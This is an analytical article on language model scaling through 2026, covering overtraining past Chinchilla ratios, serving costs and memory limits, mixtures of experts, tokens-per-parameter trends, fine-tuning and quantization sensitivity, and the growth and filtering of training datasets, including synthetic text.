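The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30 percent more compute to train than the largest one, but uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processes after training. It breaks even after 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach in about eight months. At 10 trillion tokens, it has saved 26 percent of the total compute for training and use. The smallest model is worthwhile only with very heavy use. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula has no solution, because the size term alone would exceed the target.

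By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss as Llama 3 70B would have 186 billion parameters and would have taken 58 percent as much compute to train. Meta's smaller model needs less compute per token in use, and that saving would offset the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens.

Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants and found similar savings. With 2 trillion tokens of use, replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one saves 17 percent. With 10 trillion tokens, replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one saves 28 percent.

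They also checked whether small models keep improving for so long by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss never stopped falling, but it fell more slowly than formulas based on ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predict. The last row of the table, at more than 800 tokens per parameter, is therefore probably too favourable to the small model.

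Counting operations also understates the cost of running a model. Chips reach around half of their peak speed in training, but may reach only about 1 percent when a model writes an answer one token at a time. For a model of Chinchilla-70B quality with 2 trillion tokens of use, Sardana and colleagues estimated that the Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3 percent more compute than the alternative that needs the least, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

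### Memory and speed

Generation speed is limited because chips must read every active weight from memory for each new token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, but a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has only 640 GB of memory. Meta therefore split the model between two servers, which take turns working on each token. One server can read about 27 TB a second, so a pass through all the weights takes at least 30 milliseconds. That limits each user to about 33 tokens a second unless the software drafts several tokens ahead. A 70-billion-parameter model on one server could reach about 190 tokens a second.

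Meta also tested one-byte storage for most weights in the feed-forward layers, which hold the bulk of the parameters. Based on the model's dimensions, this reduces the total to about 490 GB, which fits on a single server. It also made prompt processing up to 50 percent faster.

Some developers chose their model sizes with this limit in mind. Mistral described its 123-billion-parameter model as "designed for single-node inference", meaning it could run on one server (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). Nvidia sized Nemotron-4 340B to fit on one eight-GPU server at one byte per parameter.

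Developers had enough memory to train larger dense models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, using about 15 times PaLM's compute. There is no hard limit on serving larger models either. Erdil calculates that 2024 hardware could already run models many times larger than GPT-4, but at prices few customers would pay.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, using either text the larger model has written or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, judging by how capable, fast and cheap the models were.

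Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models in the later stages of their training. Nvidia made a 253-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 405B and trained it to match the original's outputs.

Distillation can explain why the models people use are small, but it doesn't on its own explain why the largest models stopped growing, because developers still have to train a large model to distill from. It also had little to do with Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, three months before the 405-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can't separate the effects of distillation and overtraining for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the token counts.

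Developers can also use more compute without enlarging a model by training it on synthetic data. When a model writes the training text, perhaps making many attempts for each passage that is kept, each token takes much more compute to produce. Developers can then increase total compute while keeping the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If a model generates ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, as in Erdil's example, each visible token takes 11 times as much arithmetic. In the table above, when use rises tenfold, from 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the size of the cheapest model falls from 35 billion parameters to 20 billion.

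Larger dense models also take longer to respond. At the speeds calculated above, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least five minutes on Llama 3.1 405B, but less than a minute on a 70-billion-parameter model.

New methods of training models to reason also made smaller models more attractive to develop. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the estimate is based on limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks. The methods require many experiments in which the model attempts tasks, and each experiment is slower and more expensive with a large model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI probably applied them to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

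Epoch AI is unsure how much the cost of serving contributed to that decision, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. Either motive would lead to the same small model, so the model's size can't show which mattered more.

Reasoning cannot have been the original cause, because o1 appeared more than two years after PaLM and after Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B. Reasoning also doesn't always favour small models. Erdil expects a larger model to gain more from a high budget of reasoning tokens, because a small one may lose track of its reasoning or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem.

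### From dense models to mixtures of experts

In July 2024, Li and colleagues still saw a trend towards a trillion parameters. They cited models from Mistral (141 billion parameters), DeepSeek (236 billion), xAI (314 billion) and Meta (more than 400 billion). Only Meta's model was dense. xAI's Grok-1 uses about 80 billion of its parameters for each token.

Meta had considered a mixture of experts for Llama 3 and chose a dense design because it would be more stable to train. By 2026, Meta and three other developers of large dense models had released bigger sparse ones, which Raschka lists:

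| Developer | Large dense model | Sparse model of 2026, total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 405 billion | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Nvidia | 340 billion | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Mistral | 123 billion | 1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Cohere | 111 billion | 218 billion | 25 billion |

All four increased the total number of parameters and cut the number active for each token, by factors of 2.4 to 10. Dense models stopped growing partly because the largest models are no longer dense. Developers can add experts to increase a model's knowledge with little extra computation per token, so they have less reason to build a dense model of 600 billion parameters.

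In a dense model, having fewer parameters reduces both memory use and computation per token, so it is hard to tell which of the two limited model size. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, help to separate them. If memory were the main limit, developers would have kept total parameter counts down too. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB even at half a byte each. Only 104 billion of them are active for each token, the most of any 2026 model in the gallery but still fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020. Developers with enough users to keep many chips busy will pay for memory, but they have limited the computation per token.

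### The claim of 5 percent growth a year

The research firm Omdia estimates that parameter counts of frontier models have grown about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) quotes Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell, who links much of the slowdown to agents, which get part of their performance from using software tools. Agents may have contributed recently, but dense models stopped growing well before agents were widely used.

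The growth rate depends on which models are compared and whether total or active parameters are counted. Total parameters grew by about 11 percent a year from Google's 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch in January 2021 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. They grew by 75 percent a year if the starting point is Jurassic-1, a dense model with 178 billion parameters from August 2021. If only Kimi K3's active parameters are compared with Jurassic-1's, the count fell by about 10 percent a year.

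Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. Over the same period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing the sizes of several of their most compute-intensive models, so the flat trend mainly describes developers that still publish them.

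## Tokens per parameter from 2020 to 2026

Since 2022, developers have limited the computation per token while their training compute has kept growing. As a result, much of the extra compute has gone into training on more tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 21 tokens per total parameter and 673 per active parameter, counting only the parameters used to process a given token.

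For each model, the table gives the number of tokens processed in training per total parameter and per active parameter. Most of the figures up to mid-2025 come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset of mostly open models. Those for Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open models that was last updated in February 2026. The rest come from the developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

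| Date | Model | Tokens seen | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | 379 billion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| February 2023 | LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 22 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
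| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 235B | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | about 15 | 484 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 30.5 trillion | about 30 | 953 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
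| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 60 to 82 | 2,813 to 5,625 |

BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was released four months after the Chinchilla paper but was trained on only about a tenth of the tokens per parameter that the paper recommended. GLM-130B, a Chinese model released the following month, was trained on 3 tokens per parameter. The developers of both models had probably chosen their designs before the paper came out.

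Small models have the highest ratios because developers often train a whole family on the same text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or 1,125 tokens per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a sparse model with 30 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, or 833 per total parameter and about 7,100 per active parameter.

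### Growth of 3.1 times a year

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 analysis by Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, gives the best-known growth rate. Among language models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests.

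Epoch AI's dataset has ratios for 33 models, from Chinchilla in March 2022 to LG's EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025. Of these, 27 are dense and six are sparse. A straight line through the logarithms of the ratios reproduces the published rate, and the same method can be applied to other versions of the data:

| Models | Denominator | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | Active parameters | 3.1 times |
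| All 33 | Total parameters | 2.3 times |
| 27 dense models | Either | 3.4 times |
| All except BLOOM and GLM-130B | Active parameters | 2.4 times |

Counting total instead of active parameters lowers the growth rate of tokens per parameter from 0.48 to 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, so by this measure about a quarter of the rise comes from sparse models. But the ratio rose at least as fast among dense models alone. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, had 400 tokens per active parameter, which was high for its time, but the dense Qwen2.5-32B already had 554. Most of the increase until mid-2025 therefore came from developers training models of a given size on more text.

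The growth rate is uncertain because there are few models and their ratios vary widely. The 95 percent range for the main estimate is about 2 to 4.7 times a year, and dropping two models from 2022 lowers the estimate to 2.4. The estimate also depends on which models within a family are included. The dataset contains two Llama 2 models that Meta released on the same day, one with 70 billion parameters and 29 tokens per parameter, and the other with 7 billion parameters and 286 tokens per parameter.

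Some token counts are estimates too. Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok-1 as speculative. It lists about 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2, but the tracker records that count as undisclosed. Epoch AI may have derived the figure from its estimate of the training compute, since dividing 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by six times 123 billion parameters gives nearly the same number.

If the trend had continued, a typical open model would have had about 900 tokens per active parameter in February 2026 and 1,700 in September. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are below the trend, Kimi K2.5 is close to it, and both of DeepSeek's Flash models are above it. These releases are consistent with continued growth, but there are too few of them to establish a new rate.

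### Total or active parameters?

Many of the largest sparse models still have close to Chinchilla's 20 training tokens per parameter when all their parameters are counted. Grok-1 had about 20, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large 18, DeepSeek-V3 22, Kimi K2 about 15 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 21. There are many exceptions, including Snowflake's Arctic with 7, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 55 and Qwen3 235B with 153. Moonshot AI doubled Kimi K2's ratio by training it on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5.

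DeepMind derived its ratio from dense models, so a ratio near 20 doesn't mean that these models are compute-optimal. In a sparse model, total parameters can increase with almost no change in compute, so the trade-off behind the ratio is different. Finding the best balance of parameters and training tokens for a sparse model requires a scaling law fitted to sparse models.

Active parameters are the right denominator for questions about computation. A ratio of 673 tokens per active parameter means DeepSeek used far more of its training compute on additional tokens than on computation per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with the same 49 billion active parameters would have needed about 1 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion.

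Total parameters are a better guide to how much memory a model needs and how much it can store. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 21 tokens per total parameter, but not every weight learned from all the text. The model sends each token to only six of its 384 experts, so the average expert processed one token in 64, or about 520 billion tokens. Every token uses the attention weights, so they processed all 33 trillion.

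DeepSeek's own tests suggest that total size matters most for factual recall. The company trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on almost the same number of tokens, but the Pro model has 5.6 times as many total parameters and 3.8 times as many active ones. Before any later training, the results were:

| Test | Flash (%) | Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
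| FACTS Parametric (recall of facts) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 88.6 | 88.7 |

The larger model recalled far more facts but was hardly better at these reasoning and reading tests. The contrast may exist partly because both models already scored near the maximum on the last two tests. Both parameter counts also increased, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of total size.

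Both the total and active parameter counts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are ambiguous. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram, of which it reads only a small part at a time. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. Pre-training involves predicting the next token throughout the text, so 16 billion is probably the better figure for training compute, which gives about 2,800 tokens per active parameter. The 45 trillion training tokens include images, so the token count is not directly comparable with that of a text-only model.

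### What ten times the optimal ratio costs

The Chinchilla formula, with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives an estimate of the loss penalty. Take a budget of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Meta used for Llama 3 70B. The formula puts the optimum at 246 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter. To raise the ratio tenfold without changing the compute, the developer divides the parameters by √10 and multiplies the tokens by √10:

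| | Compute-optimal | Ten times the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 246 billion | 78 billion |
| Tokens | 4.3 trillion | 13.5 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.920 | 1.929 |

Overtraining raises the loss by about 0.009, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by slightly less than one percent. The compute penalty is larger, because a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 63 percent of the budget. That model would have 195 billion parameters, however, and the overtrained one is only 40 percent of that size. Developers spend the extra training compute to reduce memory use and serving costs.

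For a developer who has already fixed the model's size at 78 billion parameters, going from 17 tokens per parameter to 173 takes ten times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.043. Overtraining therefore gives a higher loss than training a larger model with the same compute, but a lower loss than stopping early.

The gain from more training data shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter rises. For a model like Qwen3 0.6B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula estimates that limited size adds 0.43 to the loss and limited data adds only 0.02. Training on a tenth as much text would have raised the loss by just 0.03. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, and Alibaba trained on different data, but they show why 60,000 tokens per parameter makes sense only if the model has to be small.

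### Harder to fine-tune

A lower pre-training loss doesn't guarantee a better finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It also did about 2 percent worse on several general benchmarks, roughly matching a version trained on half as much text.

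They call this catastrophic overtraining. In their account, longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so the same amount of fine-tuning erases more of what it has learned, and eventually this loss outweighs the benefit of the extra text. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, and choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on only some tasks.

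The decline in OLMo-1B appeared at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Large dense models such as Llama 3 70B have even lower ratios, but nobody knows whether the decline begins at the same ratio in larger models.

Later work attributes much of the problem to the usual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how strongly small random changes to the weights affected the predictions of five open models. For two of the models, the developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, and sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of these, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning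 rose at the same point. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the learning rate constant to the end. Their models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, had a higher pre-training loss than conventionally trained ones, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best alternative. The advantage persisted in an overtraining test with 2 trillion tokens.

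The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. In their small-scale experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every model, yet sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports the same pattern in a 60-million-parameter model trained in the usual way on up to 192 billion tokens. Watts, Li and colleagues also used a training method that favours weights that can be disturbed with little increase in loss. At the longest training length, this method reduced the damage that fine-tuning on code did to the model's general language ability by 80 percent.

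That method roughly doubles the computation in each training step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end of training. They used it to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion. Compared with the standard training method, this reduced the damage from later fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent.

### Compressing overtrained models

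Quantization also changes a model's weights, by storing them with fewer bits after training. Small models often run in this compressed form on cheap hardware, so a large loss of quality would cancel part of the benefit of overtraining. Earlier studies had concluded that models trained on more tokens per parameter lose more quality when compressed.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error from 4-bit storage stayed nearly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate only briefly at the end of each run. The error was similar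 in every run. When they instead lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, longer training increased the error, which may be why the earlier studies attributed the error to the amount of data.

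## Growth of text training datasets

Developers first had to collect far more text to train models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and later they began to generate it. In 2018, Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words, or about 4.4 billion tokens. The largest total any developer had published by September 2026 was 45 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as much.

### The record since BERT

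| Date | Model | Developer | Training data in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | about 4.4 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | about 10 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 499 billion (300 billion seen) |
| February 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta | 1.4 trillion |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Meta | 15 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 trillion |
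| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | over 35 trillion |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 45 trillion, including images |

The figure for GPT-2 is an estimate. OpenAI built the model's training dataset, WebText, from web pages linked by Reddit users. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) gives its size as 40 GB and over 8 million documents, and lists the number of tokens seen in training as undisclosed. The paper approximates prose at 0.24 tokens per byte, which would put WebText at about 9.6 billion tokens. Epoch AI lists 11 billion datapoints for GPT-2, while Our World in Data gave 4 billion tokens in January 2025.

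Our World in Data and Epoch AI also differ on the size of GPT-4's training dataset, which OpenAI has not described. Our World in Data gives almost 13 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives 4.9 trillion datapoints. The figures would agree if Epoch AI's counts words and Our World in Data's counts tokens over two passes through the text, since 4.9 trillion words are about 6.5 trillion tokens.

The largest text training datasets have grown in bursts. The size of the largest dataset increased about 110-fold in the 19 months from BERT to GPT-3, but less than threefold over the next 33 months, while developers used their compute to train models with more parameters. After the Chinchilla paper, Meta's training datasets grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in 14 months, and Alibaba's reached 36 trillion a year later. Over the following 17 months, the size of the largest dataset rose by only a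 quarter.

Processing time did not limit the growth of text training datasets. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. At that speed, processing GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 11 hours.

### From web pages to a training set

Most of the text comes from web crawls, above all Common Crawl. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents the process unusually fully, because the university released both the data and the software that prepared it. Four of its models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. For web text, the main steps are:

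1. **Extraction.** Software takes the readable text out of each page's code and leaves behind menus, scripts and formatting.
2. **Basic filters.** Programs identify the language, drop pages from unwanted addresses, delete junk lines, discard documents that fail simple quality tests and remove personal information.
3. **Deduplication.** The same article may appear on many sites and in several crawls. The K2-Horizon team compared all its sources and ranked them, so that if a Wikipedia article also turned up in Common Crawl, the Wikipedia copy survived.
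4. **Quality scoring.** Small classifiers rate each document, and the developers decide which ratings to accept.

Developers then add material that a general crawl covers poorly. K2-Horizon's sources include scientific papers, patents, court opinions, programmers' forums, computer code and text in 17 languages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual data for its newest models and prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. The company also filters out web pages that programs generate in bulk from templates.

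The K2-Horizon team found that reading random documents from the corpus was one of its most useful practices, as it exposed many faults in the software.

### How much the filters remove

Deduplication alone can remove a large part of a dataset. The Pile, an open collection that EleutherAI published in 2020, originally held just over 300 billion tokens. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives 207 billion for the deduplicated version, so deduplication removed about 31 percent of the tokens.

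To filter for quality, the K2-Horizon team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers. It converted each score to a 20-step scale and sorted documents by their highest score, so a document needed only one good score to rank well.

| Quality tier | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document | Tokens left if this is the lowest tier kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 980 billion | 14.5% | 1,034 | 0.98 trillion |
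| Medium-high | 915 billion | 13.6% | 1,188 | 1.90 trillion |
| Medium | 3,278 billion | 48.5% | 986 | 5.17 trillion |
| Medium-low | 1,141 billion | 16.9% | 672 | 6.31 trillion |
| Low | 440 billion | 6.5% | 435 | 6.75 trillion |

Removing the lowest-quality tier eliminates 13 percent of the documents but only 6.5 percent of the tokens, because poor pages tend to be short. Raising the cutoff from medium to medium-high shrinks the dataset much more, from 5.2 to 1.9 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore change a dataset's size severalfold by filtering the same available text more or less strictly.

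The steps before the classifiers probably remove much more text than the classifiers do. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, while the 6.75 trillion tokens that reached the classifiers are about 5 trillion words. If the K2-Horizon team started with the whole archive, no more than a few percent of it reached the classifiers. Much of the removed text would be duplicates, since the archive contains many crawls of the same sites.

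### Text written by models

About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's corpus are synthetic, more than all the web text that the team scored. A large part of this text, as *K2-Horizon* describes, grew out of some 250 million mathematics problems:

| Text produced | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Solutions with reasoning, by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 800 billion |
| Solutions with reasoning, by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | 424 billion |
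| Qwen3's solutions rewritten as study guides | 566 billion |
| Qwen3's solutions rewritten as debates, interviews and other dialogues | 1.5 trillion |
| Tutoring sessions between two copies of GPT-OSS-120B | 38 billion |

These add up to 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per problem. The tokens count as unique because the texts all differ, but the rewritten versions contain much the same mathematics as the solutions. A trillion tokens of this kind probably contain less new information than a trillion tokens written by many different people.

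Repetition is the main danger at this scale, because a model writing millions of exercises tends to produce similar ones. For each programming task, the team gave GPT-OSS a different combination of an algorithm, a snippet of real code and settings such as difficulty and field of application. This produced 259 million tasks, and even tasks about the same algorithm shared on average only about 1 percent of their five-token sequences. The team also checked for repetition by compressing samples of the corpus, since repetitive text compresses better, and found that its final synthetic data compressed much like natural web text and code.

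The tutoring sessions were less varied than the team intended. The team wanted a student model to make mistakes and correct them with a teacher's help, but in at least half of the sessions, the teacher accepted the student's first answer.

The team did not check most of the solutions for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would remove more good text than bad. It did remove faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops. The argument is strongest for isolated mistakes, because an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

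Some synthetic text can be produced without a model. The team appended questions, such as which words occur exactly three times, to its best web documents, and a program computed the answers.

DeepSeek removed machine-made pages from its training data, citing concern about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models become less accurate and more repetitive. A developer can control how varied its own generated text is, but not the variety of pages that someone else has produced in bulk.

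Synthetic text makes recent totals hard to compare with older ones. In 2024, Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, none of them generated by other language models. Microsoft trained Phi-4, released later that year, on about 10 trillion tokens, 55 percent of them synthetic or rewritten. The American company Arcee trained its 2025 model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, using a dataset with more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. K2-Horizon's corpus has about 12 trillion non-synthetic tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

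K2-Horizon's results suggest that this kind of text helps with some skills more than others. Before its final stage of training, the largest model beat four finished open models of similar size on two mathematics tests, AIME 2026 and GSM8K. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, it scored 89.5 percent, below the other four, which scored between 89.7 and 92.8. The models differ in many other ways, but this pattern would fit with worked solutions teaching a model to reason without giving it many new facts.

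### Is the growth rate 3.7 or 3 times a year?

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 per year since 2010. Our World in Data, using an earlier version of the same data, wrote that they had tripled every year. Over a decade, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 480,000 and the second to about 59,000.

Small academic datasets in the early years make both rates higher. Before 2020, many researchers tested language models on standard collections such as the Penn Treebank, with under a million words, or WikiText-2, with two million. More than 20 entries from 2015 to 2020 in Epoch AI's table are this size. From November 2023, every entry is larger than a trillion. Researchers continued to use small datasets, but the models trained on them no longer appear in the table.

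The median language dataset in the table had 17 million datapoints in 2013, 2 million in 2017 and 7.6 trillion in 2024. From 2017 to 2024, the median grew almost ninefold a year, while each year's largest dataset only doubled annually, from 130 billion datapoints to 18 trillion.

Some early text collections were also larger than the trend suggests. The table lists Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, with 390 billion datapoints, slightly more than GPT-3. The 2007 n-gram table was built from an even larger collection of two trillion tokens.

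Several other ways to measure growth from the same table give lower rates:

| Comparison | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All language models, Epoch AI's estimate | 2010 to 2025 | 3.7 times |
| All language models, Our World in Data's estimate | 2010 to 2024 | 3 times |
| 65 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP | 2020 to 2025 | 2.9 times |
| The same models without gpt-oss-120b | 2020 to 2025 | 2.8 times |
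| GPT-3's 300 billion tokens seen to Qwen3's 36 trillion | 2020 to 2025 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-3's 499-billion-token dataset to Qwen3's 36 trillion | 2020 to 2025 | 2.4 times |
| Record dataset, from Word2Vec to Qwen3 | 2013 to 2025 | 1.8 times |

The two rows for large models come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the dataset sizes, excluding Google's PaLI, whose entry is a count of images. A growth rate of 2.4 to 2.9 times a year describes large language models since GPT-3 better than 3.7 times does, and it does not depend on the datasets academics were using in 2015.

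The table gives some dataset sizes in words and others in tokens, but this inconsistency matters less for the trend. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion is three quarters of 499 billion tokens, so it must be in words. The entry for DBRX, a 2024 model, is 9 trillion, although Databricks reported 12 trillion tokens. The entries for Llama 3 and Qwen3 are in tokens. The difference is negligible compared with growth of many orders of magnitude, but it is large enough to change the ranking of the largest recent models.

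The table's entry for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, is an outlier at 150 trillion datapoints, which would be four times the size of Qwen3's dataset. The number appears to have been calculated from training compute. Dividing the model's estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times 150 trillion gives 5.4 billion parameters, close to the roughly 5 billion that the model uses for each token. The entry for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, is only 23 trillion, and OpenAI would have had little reason to train the larger model on six times as much text. If part of the compute went into reinforcement learning or repeated passes over the data, the calculation would overstate the dataset's size, so the entry is not good evidence that anyone has trained on 150 trillion distinct tokens.

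### Have the totals levelled off since April 2025?

If training datasets had grown 3.7 times a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 220 trillion by September 2026, or about 140 trillion at 2.6 times a year. The largest published total by then was 45 trillion. Comparing that total with Qwen3's may overstate recent growth, because the 45 trillion tokens include images. Meta had already reported about 40 trillion tokens of mixed data for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

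The developers that still publish totals have not all stopped adding data:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion (December 2024) | 33 trillion (April 2026) | 2.2 times |
| Moonshot AI | 15.5 trillion (July 2025) | 30.5 trillion (January 2026) | 2.0 times |
| Meituan | over 20 trillion (September 2025) | over 35 trillion (June 2026) | about 1.8 times |
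| Zhipu AI | 23 trillion (August 2025) | 28.5 trillion (February 2026) | 1.2 times |

All four developers began well below Alibaba's total and moved towards it, but none of these releases clearly passed it. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* page reports a training run of millions of chip-days, so the company stopped at a similar total despite having the means for a very large run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot's later total also includes data other than text. This looks like a real slowdown in the growth of the largest datasets among developers of open models.

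Other models released in 2026 used much smaller training datasets. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists training stages totaling about 8.2 trillion tokens for a South Korean model. Its developers had planned about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage alone but ended it after 6.4 trillion.

*Motif 3* (2026), on another South Korean model, reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The developers calculate that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared. This difference of at least 20 percent is nearly as large as the rise in the record token count since Qwen3.

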